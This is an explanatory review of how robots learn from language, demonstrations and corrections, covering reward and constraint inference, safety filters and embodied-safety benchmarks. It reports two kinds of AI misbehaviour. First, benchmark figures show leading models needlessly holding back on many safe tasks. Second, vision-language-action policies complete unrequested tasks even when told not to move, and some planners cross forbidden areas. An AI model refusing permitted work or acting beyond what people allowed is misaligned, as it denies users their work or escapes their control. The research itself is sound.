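When the teacher could see everything, messages and demonstrations led to almost the same score, but the learners had picked up different things. To find out what, the researchers inferred a reward function from each learner's choices, much as a robot would. Learners who had watched demonstrations better understood that circles are good in general. Only those who had read messages from a teacher with a full view gave the right extra weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. A teacher might pick up a pink circle because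 it is pink, because it is a circle, or because it is both, and can say which in a message. But many teachers with a full view wrote about the best objects first and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. A demonstration includes such details even if the teacher doesn't think of them.

The experiments only partly support the idea that demonstrations are safer than language when people and robots perceive a scene differently, as they often do. In the experiments, the learner could always see every feature, and only the teacher lacked some. A robot that cannot sense wet paint has the opposite problem, and it will not learn what to avoid next time from either a sentence about paint or a path around it.

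### Teachers that have to invent their own language

The people in these experiments already shared useful words such as "hollow" and "triangle". In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks that started with no shared words. The teacher network received the value of every colour and shape. It could send either a message of ten symbols, which had no meaning at first, or two demonstrations, each with three objects and the best choice among them. The student network then chose from three new objects.

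On assignments of values that the networks had not met in training, demonstrations worked better than messages when there were three colours and three shapes, but messages worked better with four or more of each. As the task grew, results with messages stayed roughly level while results with demonstrations fell. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations such as "red is good".

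Demonstrations beat messages on the easiest task, but this result calls for caution. Three colours and three shapes allow only 3! × 3! = 36 assignments of values, and the networks trained on 80% of them. The networks that used messages did well on the assignments they had trained on and worse on the rest, which suggests that they had too few examples to invent a general language, something people who talk to a robot don't have to do.

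With four colours and four shapes, there are about 450 billion ways to pick five demonstrations but only about 3.3 billion messages of five symbols, so the number of possible signals does not explain why messages worked better either. Messages seem to have worked better because they came to stand for generalisations. When the teacher had trained on only 5% of the assignments, students that received demonstrations did no better than chance, while those that received messages still did well above it. In one such run, the teacher used only two different messages for all the assignments, so a message could not have been a code for one particular set of values.

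### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

Both the best messages in the human games and those of the networks were descriptions. But people also give robots instructions, which tell them what to do now. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues work out when each is more useful. They assume that a helpful speaker wants the listener to earn as much reward as possible over H choices. The speaker can see the situation in which the listener will make the first choice, but not the later ones. The value of an utterance u is then

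U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

U_present is the reward the listener can expect in the situation the speaker sees, and U_future is the average expected reward over all the situations that might come later. The horizon H measures how independently the listener will act. If H = 1, the speaker will be there to advise on every choice, while a large H means the listener will mostly be on its own.

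The mushrooms come in three colours and three textures. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a plain texture 0 and stripes −1. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and texture values, so a spotted green one is worth 3. Each patch holds three different mushrooms. Suppose the patch the speaker can see holds three red mushrooms, one spotted, one plain and one striped.

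The instruction "take the spotted red one" earns 1 point here. In later patches it helps only if there is another spotted red mushroom, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise a literal listener picks at random. This works out at an average of 0.25 points. The description "green is worth 2" is no help now, because nothing in the patch is green, and a random choice among these three earns 0 on average. But about three in four later patches contain something green, and the listener can expect about 1.28 points from each patch overall. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

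| H | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.15 |

The description becomes more useful than the instruction as soon as the listener has one more choice to make alone. Speakers can often do better than either by describing a feature that matters both now and later. In the simulations, speakers moved from instructions to descriptions as H grew and eventually used only descriptions.

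Instructions held up better than descriptions when each patch contained more mushrooms, because describing one feature then often fails to single out the best mushroom. A robot arm can take a huge number of paths across a table, so an instruction like "go round the left side" should keep its advantage for the movement the person is watching. A description like "coffee near the laptop is bad" should be more useful for the mugs the robot carries later, when nobody is watching.

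### What an instruction gives away

A listener can get more out of an instruction by asking why the speaker gave it. Someone who says "take the spotted red one" when a plain and a striped red one are also available probably likes spots. Sumers and colleagues model a listener that reasons this way about the reward weights w:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

Here s is the patch the speaker can see, and P(u | w, s, H) is the probability that a speaker with wishes w and horizon H would choose the utterance u. This probability comes from the Boltzmann model, with U(u) as the value of each option. The listener doesn't know H, so it sums over several possible values. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking mainly about this patch, while a description suggests they were thinking further ahead.

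A listener that assumes the wrong H, or how far ahead the speaker is planning, can misinterpret what the speaker says. In simulations by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, some speakers cared only about the present patch. A listener that believed they were planning further ahead read too much into their words and did worse than one that took them literally.

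The researchers tested the model on people. Ninety-nine participants played a mushroom guide and each advised 28 tourists, choosing an instruction or a description from menus. Participants could see one patch, and the tourist would visit either that patch alone or that patch and one or three more. Of the 2,772 utterances, 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 were descriptions. As the model predicts, participants preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions when there were more.

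The researchers gave these utterances to simulated listeners and measured their average reward in later patches, where a perfect listener would earn 1.75. They also measured the regret, or reward lost, when the listener went on learning from its own experience.

| How the listener interprets the utterance | Reward in later patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No utterance, experience only | – | 12.14 |
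| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assuming H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assuming H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knowing the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Inferring H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Even a literal listener learned faster than one without advice, and every listener that reasoned about the speaker did better still. But this reasoning helped only with instructions, where it raised the reward in later patches by 0.42 on average. With descriptions, it lowered the reward by 0.07. In the model, a speaker exaggerates if this improves the listener's choices, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, so the listener doubts the numbers. The participants, however, almost always told the truth. A robot that used this model would therefore do better to interpret descriptions literally and infer the reasons behind instructions.

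People's choice of words can also hint at what they want. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, consider a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also the most expensive, someone who saw only the booking might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. But the customer could have said "the expensive flight", so naming the airline suggests that they cared about the airline instead.

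Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from a game in which one player had hidden preferences about eight features of flights and the other had to book flights for that player. They compared three ways of inferring the preferences. One used only the flight a message referred to, another used only what the words suggested about preferences, and the third used both. They tested how often the inferred preferences picked the best of three flights in new sets, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

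| Evidence used | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| The flight referred to | 52.8% |
| The words | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

The first row is close to learning from a demonstration, since it treats the message only as a choice of flight. But it understates what a demonstration could offer, because the model had to work out from the message which flight the customer meant and was right only 74% of the time, whereas a click on the flight would have removed that error.

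Words helped most at the start, because people tend to mention what they care about most. In later rounds, the choices added more than the words did, because people kept mentioning the same things while each new choice of flight gave some evidence about all eight features. Lin and colleagues suggest that choices could matter even more in complex tasks, since people find it hard to put exact trade-offs into words. In the mug example, a person might never say how many extra seconds a wider detour is worth, but they show it each time they guide the arm.

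### Moving in order to be understood

Most of these comparisons may be unfair to demonstrations, because people chose their words to teach but, when demonstrating, simply did the task well. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner washes their hands after touching the raw meat, but if they were teaching a beginner, they might do it slowly and in full view so that the beginner notices that it matters.

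Instead of a person who picks a path for its reward, as in standard inverse reinforcement learning, Ho and colleagues model a teacher who picks a path because it would lead an observer to the right reward:

P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher picks the most informative path. The same principle explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2. Both sets fit the concept, but a beginner who saw only 2s might think the concept was "the number two".

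In the first experiment, about 60 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal, and half had to show a partner where it was. Suppose the goal is in the top right corner and another possible goal is in the bottom right. Going right first would fit both, so a teacher should go up first. For the two goals that the direction of approach could help identify, people showing the goal took the more informative path in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task.

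A second experiment, also with about 60 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or carried a points penalty. People who were demonstrating the task took detours over several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them, as if to signal that these tiles were safe. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were simply doing the task. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the demonstrators' paths, even though it assumed that they were simply doing the task. This fits Milli and Dragan's finding that a robot can learn well from teachers even when it doesn't assume that they are teaching.

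Demonstrations can convey more than the coloured-shape games suggest, but people don't always use them that way. In the 2020 game, the demonstrators knew that their own score would not count, yet most still played for the highest score, and the researchers found no clear teaching strategy among the others. They had only eight seconds, whereas demonstrators in the experiments by Ho and colleagues could loop over safe tiles without penalty. A person guiding a robot's arm usually has time for a detour. This could help a robot that infers rewards, but one that copies movements would probably learn the detour as part of the task.

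Even a good teacher can demonstrate only with objects that are present. To convey "keep drinks away from electronics" by demonstration alone, the teacher would have to fetch several drinks and several devices and hope that the robot inferred the two categories.

### From coloured shapes to physical skills

Physical skills are a large part of what robots have to learn, and all these games leave them out. The players could already move their figure and only had to learn a rule. Sumers and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the balance between telling and showing may differ for physical skills. Teachers of music, dance, cooking, sport and surgery have large specialist vocabularies and still rely heavily on showing.

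Some of the best evidence on this comes from archaeologists who teach people to make stone tools to study how language might have evolved. In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) taught 30 beginners to strike flakes from identical bricks using the alternating method, which involves turning the piece over after each blow and striking the next flake from the scar left by the last. Ten people only watched an expert, ten could also communicate with the expert by gestures, and ten watched, listened to explanations and could ask questions. Half an hour later, they all had to use the method alone.

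| Teaching | Flakes made by the method, with the expert | Flakes made by the method, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 6% | 2% |
| Gestures | 59% | 5% |
| Watching and speech | 80% | 53% |

People taught only with gestures followed the method fairly well with the expert beside them, but they retained almost none of it when working alone. Those who had heard it explained retained much of it. Lombao and colleagues attribute this to concepts such as "percussion platform", the surface the toolmaker strikes, which help people understand and remember what they are doing. The speech group could also ask questions, so some of its advantage may come from conversation and not just from words.

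Speech made much less difference to the blows themselves. The researchers measured how much stone each person removed per blow. The speech group averaged 14.0, the gesture group 10.4 and the group that only watched 6.0, while the expert reached 23.0. The difference between the speech and gesture groups was not statistically significant.

None of these learners had to rely on words alone. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) tested that case in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*. They gave 71 people five minutes of teaching and then twenty minutes to make as many usable stone flakes as they could.

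| Teaching | People | Share of flakes that were usable | Mean length of cutting edge (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.15 | 18.8 |
| Speech only | 23 | 0.19 | 18.6 |
| Gestures only | 27 | 0.27 | 24.7 |
| Both | 11 | 0.30 | 28.7 |

People taught by speech alone did no better than untaught people on any of the study's four measures, and worse than those taught by gestures. Adding speech to gestures made no significant difference, but with only 11 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a modest one. Cataldo and colleagues also review three earlier toolmaking experiments, none of which found that adding speech to gestures produced significantly better tools.

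Lombao and colleagues counted how often people followed a sequence of steps, a rule that fits into a sentence, while Cataldo and colleagues measured the quality of the flakes, which depends on the angle and force of each blow. Beginners can also work out some of the skill of striking by themselves. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie gave 28 people stones and a puzzle that required a cutting tool (*Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, 2022), and the 25 who knew nothing about toolmaking discovered early techniques without any teaching. Everyone in Lombao and colleagues' study had at least watched the expert, so their figures don't show how much of this skill beginners could have worked out alone.

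How far these results apply to a robot depends on what the robot can already do. A robot arm with a working motion planner is much like the players in the coloured-shape games, because it can carry a mug anywhere on the table and lacks only the rule about laptops. A description is likely to help such a robot more than another demonstration would, provided the robot can recognise the things described. A robot that has not yet learned to pour or fold is more like a beginner holding a hammerstone, and a person may not be able to teach it much by talking alone.

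## Which channel can tell a robot what it must not do?

A spoken ban such as "never carry liquid over electronics" covers situations nobody has shown the robot. A demonstration contains only behaviour that the person allows, so a robot that learns from demonstrations has to infer the ban from what the person avoided, such as carrying coffee over a laptop. But people leave many actions out of any one movement, mostly because they had no reason to do them.

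### Inferring a ban from what people avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to tell which omissions in a person's demonstrations matter. The robot starts with a known reward function, such as "be quick", and works out which trajectories a person with that goal would probably choose. If the person never chooses some of these, the robot has reason to think they are forbidden.

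In the choice model, a ban removes options from the choice set, and the remaining options share the probability. In the three-path example, where the reward is "be quick", path A across the laptop has a probability of 0.787, and the detours B and C have 0.107 each. If A is banned, only B and C remain, and they are equally slow, so each has a probability of 0.5. A demonstration of B is therefore 4.7 times as likely with the ban as without it, and three such demonstrations are about 100 times as likely.

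More generally, if a ban rules out trajectories that would otherwise have a total probability of p, it makes each demonstration 1/(1 − p) times as likely. For a path that a hurried person would take only one time in a hundred, the factor is 1.01, and the robot would need about 460 demonstrations to reach a combined factor of 100. Demonstrations therefore reveal very little about bans on things people rarely have reason to do. In a simulated grid world, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban. This is a serious weakness for safety rules, many of which concern rare situations.

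The factor of 100 also compares the ban with only one alternative. Other explanations fit the same demonstrations of B:

| Explanation | Probability of one demonstration | Probability of three |
|---|---|---|
| Be quick, no ban | 0.107 | 0.001 |
| Be quick, never take A | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Be quick, never take A or C | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the laptop, no ban | 0.468 | 0.103 |
| Stay near the person, no ban | 0.787 | 0.487 |

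Scobee and Sastry point out that a ban on everything the person didn't do always fits the demonstrations best. Their algorithm therefore adds one small ban at a time and stops when the next would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same idea as a trade-off between the likelihood of the demonstrations and the size of the ban.

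"Stay near the person" is also a better explanation than the ban on A, and it forbids nothing. The algorithm doesn't consider it because it takes the reward as given. One remedy is to learn the reward from behaviour recorded before the restriction existed. Scobee and Sastry did this with people walking across a floor, first without an obstacle and then with one. From the walks of 16 volunteers, the algorithm inferred that something was blocking the middle, though it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. In the mug example, the robot could learn the reward by watching how the person carries coffee across the table when the laptop is in another room.

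Even if the robot is right that path A is off limits, it doesn't know how widely the ban applies, or whether the person was unable to take that path. Scobee and Sastry use the example of a car that never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates hard because its engine is weak. Their method treats both as constraints, but a robot with a better engine should keep only the speed limit.

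The method also requires every demonstration to respect the ban, so if even one carelessly passes over the laptop, the method rules out the ban as a possible constraint. Later work starts from the same formulation. For example, *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends it from grids to continuous movement and tests it on a pendulum.

### What a stop adds

When a person stops the robot, they give it an example of behaviour they don't want, which a demonstration doesn't provide. Suppose the arm sets off along path A. For someone who only wants speed, letting it continue is worth 2 and stopping it is worth 0, so they would stop it with a probability of 1 / (1 + 7.39) = 0.119. Someone who forbids path A would always stop it. One stop therefore favours the ban by a factor of 8.4, compared with 4.7 for one demonstration of B.

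This assumes that the person is watching, reacts in time and has no other reason to stop the arm. But the person may have stopped it because the mug was tipping or a child had run into the room. A stop also doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, tested how much a few words add to a bare "no". In their simulation, an agent stacked ten coloured blocks into a tower without knowing the rules about which colours could go where. A simulated teacher objected as soon as the agent made a legal tower impossible. One version of the agent used the whole correction, such as "No, put red blocks on blue blocks", while the other used only the "no" and the block or tower the teacher pointed at. Neither version knew any colour words at the start.

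The sentence can mean either that every red block must sit on a blue one or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The agent chooses between these rules by assuming that a correction means its last action broke the rule. If the teacher points at a tower in which a red block sits on a yellow one, the tower breaks only the first rule. The same reasoning helps the agent learn what "red" looks like.

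Each version built 50 towers under each of four sets of rules. The version that used the words made fewer mistakes in all four. The difference was large when three rules all mentioned red, because what it learned about red from one rule helped with the others, and much smaller when the three rules shared no colours. With a single rule to learn, both versions eventually stopped making mistakes. But by then the version without words had built up 25 rules about groups of blocks with labels such as "C15", which a person could hardly check or repeal.

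When the agent without words could not decide between two possible rules, it broke one to see whether the teacher would object. This is harmless with coloured blocks, but a robot that used the same method to find out whether it may carry coffee over a laptop could damage the laptop. The teacher was also a program that never made a mistake or lost patience, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human teachers.

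### From a sentence to a safe controller

A robot that has understood a ban still has to keep its motors from breaking it. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a system that does this for a wheeled robot, in four steps:

1. A vision-language model takes the sentence, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", and the camera image, and draws a box around the matching part of the image.
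2. The robot uses its depth camera to project the box onto the floor and adds the result to its map of forbidden regions.
3. It calculates every position and heading from which it could no longer avoid entering a forbidden region, even with the best possible steering. This unsafe set is larger than the region itself, because a moving robot needs room to turn.
4. An ordinary planner drives the robot as long as it stays outside the unsafe set. At the edge, a safety filter takes over and steers it away.

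Santos and colleagues also gave the same forbidden regions to a planner that had no filter and only attached a high penalty to entering them. In a simulated hallway, this robot slowed down in front of an expensive rug, found no other route and drove over it. A penalty lets the planner accept a violation in order to reach the goal, as the weighted sum for the mug did. With the filter, the robot kept off the rug and out of a home gym in simulation, and a real robot stayed out of the taped area. The real robot took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 for a robot that had no information about the tape and drove through it.

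The ban has to arrive in time. Recalculating the unsafe set took about three seconds in the home gym. When the command came 12 seconds into the drive, the robot was already too close to the banned area to stay out completely, so the filter could only get it out again as fast as possible.

Other systems turn sentences into formal rules. Appelgren and Lascarides's agent writes logical formulas that a planner must satisfy. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written laboratory rules into conditions that software can check while a robot works, and provides 812 annotated examples based on 203 rules. Formal rules suit constraints on the order of steps, which a region on the floor can't represent.

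The assurance these methods give depends on their weakest step. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical support and from methods that have only worked in tests. The filter of Santos and colleagues formally guarantees that the robot will stay out of the marked region, provided the update comes in time and the model of the robot's motion is accurate. Whether that region is the one the person meant depends on the vision-language model, which offers no such guarantee.

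### Vague words, missed objects and exceptions

Santos and colleagues compared different wordings of the same ban. With "floormat and weights", the system marked an area 0.83 times the size of the real one. With "exercise station", it marked about four times the real area, covering most of the room. In the hallway, rewording the ban on the rug made little difference. A word like "careful" is even harder to interpret because it names neither an object nor a place. "Be careful with the coffee" could mean moving slowly, keeping the mug level or staying away from people, and the robot would have to ask or guess.

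If the vision-language model fails to recognise the laptop, it marks no region and the filter has nothing to enforce. The robot then behaves as if the person had said nothing, and the person may not find out until the mug is over the keyboard. A push would still work, since it doesn't require the robot to recognise anything.

A ban can also conflict with the goal. If every route to the person crosses a laptop, a robot that is only penalised for crossing it may do so anyway, while one with a strict ban will never deliver the coffee. The person would presumably prefer to be told about the conflict. Appelgren and Lascarides's agent assumed that a legal tower was always possible, which was true in their simulation. When its rules seemed to make one impossible, it changed its estimates of the blocks' colours until it found a plan, and if that failed, it stacked the remaining blocks at random.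 A household robot built this way might reclassify the laptop as something else so that it could find a permitted route.

People rarely state the exceptions to their rules. "Never carry liquid over electronics" presumably doesn't apply when the liquid is in a sealed bottle, or when the keyboard below is broken and about to be thrown away. A more specific rule would avoid this problem but cover fewer new situations. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) examines this trade-off for written rules.

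There is indirect evidence on how well current models judge when a restriction is needed. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, gave models a task and an image and asked whether a robot should go ahead, refuse, ask a question or proceed under restrictions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model told the robot to go ahead when it shouldn't have, and in which it held back on a safe task:

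| Model | Went ahead wrongly | Held back needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 7.0% | 17.4% |

The strongest models rarely missed a danger, but they held back on almost half of the safe tasks. "Holding back" includes adding an unnecessary precaution, so some of these cases would not have annoyed anyone. Training the small Qwen model on 40,000 safety examples gave it a better balance on single images, but on sequences of images it held back on 71.9% of the safe steps.

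Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, choosing the right response, identifying the risk and proposing suitable handling in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. The standard was fairly lenient, since an answer that called for restrictions passed if it included half of the expected ones. The tasks didn't include spoken bans with hidden exceptions, but a model that restricts so many safe tasks would probably also apply a ban too widely.

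### Do robots keep to stated limits?

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose models kept to written limits. For example, one robot could lift up to 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with both. The model had to point out the objects in a picture that the robot could handle. Across 164 combinations of limit and picture, models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The models had to estimate weights and shapes from the picture, so these errors don't show that they misunderstood the written limits.

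These results date from September 2025. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newer robotics model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, which tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure. Even so, the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

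These models reason about what a robot should do and leave the movements to another system, often a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations. Kim and colleagues find little evidence so far for safety measures built into such policies. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a basic restraint, doing nothing when nobody has asked for anything. They placed six policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks and ran each from the same 200 starting positions, changing only the instruction.

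With an empty instruction, all six policies moved the arm every time. Five of them completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of the runs. The sixth rarely completed anything but usually reached for the stove. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" didn't stop any of the policies, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks. The sixth policy almost entirely stopped following ordinary instructions, and its success rate fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

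Two of the policies also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". They never stayed still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of the runs. When the instruction was possible, the same two policies carried out the right task more than 90% of the time, so the wording determined which task they did but did not affect whether they acted.

The training data explain much of this. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends with a finished task, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. The data therefore contain no examples in which the right response is to do nothing. The same gap makes bans hard to infer from demonstrations, and here a verbal instruction did not make up for it. The tests used one simulated kitchen, no dangerous tasks and only one wording of the request not to move, so they don't show how often such a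 policy would ignore "not over the laptop".

Jang and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was a check outside the policy that compared the movement the policy proposed for the instruction with the one it proposed for an empty instruction. If the two were nearly identical, the check kept the arm still. This worked well for five policies, but for the sixth it blocked 22% of proper instructions and let through 34% of nonsense ones.

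The other remedy was to train one of the policies on examples of holding still in response to an empty or meaningless instruction. The researchers did this three times, and none of the three policies completed a task when given such an instruction, though the arm often drifted. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, the policies still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as a policy without this training.

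## Why does a sentence leave the movement open, and what fills the gap?

A robot arm cannot carry out a sentence directly. Its motors need a position, speed or force many times a second, and "put the cup down gently by the sink" contains none of these. People often sum this up by saying that language lacks physical grounding, which can mean three different things:

- **Reference.** The words don't settle which objects and places they are about. There may be two cups, and if the person adds "on the left", it could be their left or the robot's.
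- **Magnitude.** The words don't give amounts, such as how far from the sink, how hard, or when to let go.
- **Feasibility.** The words don't tell the robot whether it can do this here, with its own gripper and a counter full of dishes.

### Words without experience, experience without words

The worry about reference goes back to *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, in which Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, so each lookup only leads to more lookups. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, and compared that learner to a computer program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape.

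Harnad objected that attaching a camera to the program would not be enough, because the program would still have to pick out the things a symbol refers to. He proposed that a system should learn from its senses to detect horses, for example, by the features that distinguish them from everything they could be confused with, and then attach the word "horse" to that detector. Other words could be defined using words that already have detectors. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions? (2008)* develops this idea, using graph theory to look for a small set of dictionary words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions alone.

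Networks trained on captioned pictures now learn something like Harnad's detectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI and expected neural networks to be part of the solution. He also asked whether symbols can mean anything to the system itself, but someone who wants a robot to tidy the kitchen only needs it to pick up the right cup.

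Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, was interested in people who can't put their experience into words, unlike Harnad's learner, who has words but no experience. Someone can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance, or while being completely wrong about how they do it. Because the difficulty lies with the speaker, even a robot that understood every word would face it. A person who wants the cup put down gently probably can't say how fast their own hand moves when they do it.

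### Which cup, how gently, and can it be done?

Of the three claims, the one about reference has weakened the most. As Yao and colleagues describe, robots can now use models trained on images and text together to find the object that a command mentions. They still make mistakes, but some of what looks like missing grounding is ordinary ambiguity. If there are two cups on the table, a human helper would also have to ask which one, and "the blue one" would be enough. When the person and the robot face each other across the counter, "left" could mean the person's left or the robot's, and the robot only has to find out which.

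Magnitude is harder. Suppose the cup and its contents weigh 0.4 kg. If the cup reaches the counter at 5 cm per second, its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 0.0005 joules. At 50 cm per second it is 0.05 joules, a hundred times as much. "Gently" presumably rules out the second speed, but a robot can't tell from the word whether to use 3 or 8 cm per second, and the right choice depends on whether the cup is porcelain or steel.

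Language can express such amounts, though, as in "Lower it at five centimetres a second and let go once the counter is carrying its weight." People leave these amounts out because they don't know the numbers, as Polanyi's argument would suggest, and because other people don't need them. The claim about magnitude is therefore true of how people speak, but much less true of what language can express.

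Feasibility is a separate matter from what the person wants. Better wording would rarely settle it, because the speaker usually doesn't know what the robot can do either. Guiding the arm through the task by hand does settle it, at least for that starting position and arrangement of dishes.

One advantage of leaving the movement open is that the same sentence works for a robot with two fingers or five, and for one standing on the other side of the sink. A recording of one arm's joint angles is of little direct use to an arm with different proportions.

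### Eight words and 11,200 numbers

Suppose the person guides the arm through the whole task in eight seconds. The robot records 14 numbers a hundred times a second: seven joint angles, the gripper opening and six readings from a force sensor in the wrist. That makes 14 × 100 × 8 = 11,200 numbers, compared with eight words.

The recording shows which cup the person meant, where it went, when the gripper opened, and how fast the cup was moving when it touched the counter. The forces are less clear because, depending on where the person holds the arm, the sensor may pick up their push along with the weight of the cup and the contact with the counter. The recording also contains many things the person never thought about, such as the angle of the elbow and a pause halfway.

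The amount of data is therefore a poor guide to how much the robot has learned about the person's intent. Sampling twice as often would give 22,400 numbers and almost no new information, because each reading is nearly predictable from its neighbours. Information theory makes the distinction exact. The information that a signal D carries about a goal G is

I(G; D) = H(G) − H(G | D)

where H(G) is the robot's uncertainty about the goal before the signal, in bits, and H(G | D) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. However long the signal is, it can never carry more than H(G).

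Suppose the robot knows that the person wants this cup by the sink, but is unsure whether the wish applies to all cups or only this one, whether the cup should be near the sink or just away from the edge of the counter, and whether the slow movement is meant to protect the cup or to avoid noise. These three uncertainties give 2³ = 8 possible goals, or 3 bits of uncertainty if the goals are equally likely. If the person would have moved the arm in the same way under all eight, the recording carries no information about which is right. "The baby's asleep" could tell the robot that the slow movement is meant to avoid noise, which would remove one bit of uncertainty. If the robot were unsure only about how fast to lower the cup, the recording would be far more informative than the word "gently".

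More demonstrations help only if they vary the features that don't matter. *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018) notes that a learner often needs many demonstrations before it can ignore distracting objects, coincidences, the camera angle and the speed. As a rough illustration, suppose the first demonstration has 20 accidental features, each with a one in two chance of recurring in any later one. On average, 20/2ⁿ of them will recur in all of the next n demonstrations, which is five features after two more demonstrations and less than one after five more. But if the person always uses the same counter, no number of demonstrations will show that the counter doesn't matter.

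### Choosing from a list of skills

Robots can nevertheless put cups down by sinks, so something has to supply what the sentence leaves out. Engineers have tried several ways of doing this:

| Method | What it needs besides the sentence | What it produces | Where the movement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among skills | A list of skills and each one's chance of success | The next skill to use | Skills learned beforehand |
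| Writing a reward function | Measurable features and a physics model | A score for movements | An optimiser |
| Writing code | Perception and movement routines | A program | The movement routines |
| Writing a spatial map | Positions of objects | A 3D grid of good and bad places | A motion planner |
| Vision-language-action model | Camera images, and labelled demonstrations for training | Robot actions | The demonstrations |
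| Two levels | Camera images and a trained policy | Short commands for the policy | The policy |

SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, is an influential example of choosing among skills. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the cup". A language model estimates how useful each skill would be as the next step, given the person's request and the steps taken so far. A separate network, the value function, looks at the current situation and estimates the chance that the skill would succeed. The robot multiplies the two:

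score = usefulness × chance of success

Here is an example with invented numbers. The cup is on a table, the sink is across the room, and the robot's hand is empty.

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup down by the sink | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Go to the sink | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.114 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.026 |

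If it went by the words alone, the robot would try to put down a cup it isn't holding. Taking the chance of success into account corrects this, so the robot picks up the cup first. It then adds this step to the record, scores all the skills again, and repeats this until "done" gets the highest score.

SayCan addresses feasibility, but only for the skills on its list. If the list has one skill for putting things down, "gently" changes nothing, and the robot puts the cup down at whatever speed it learned in training. Multiplying a skill's relevance by its chance of success can also favour an easy step over a necessary one. If a kettle hides the cup and the chance of picking it up falls to 0.10, that skill scores 0.025. "Go to the sink" now scores highest, and the robot sets off without the cup.

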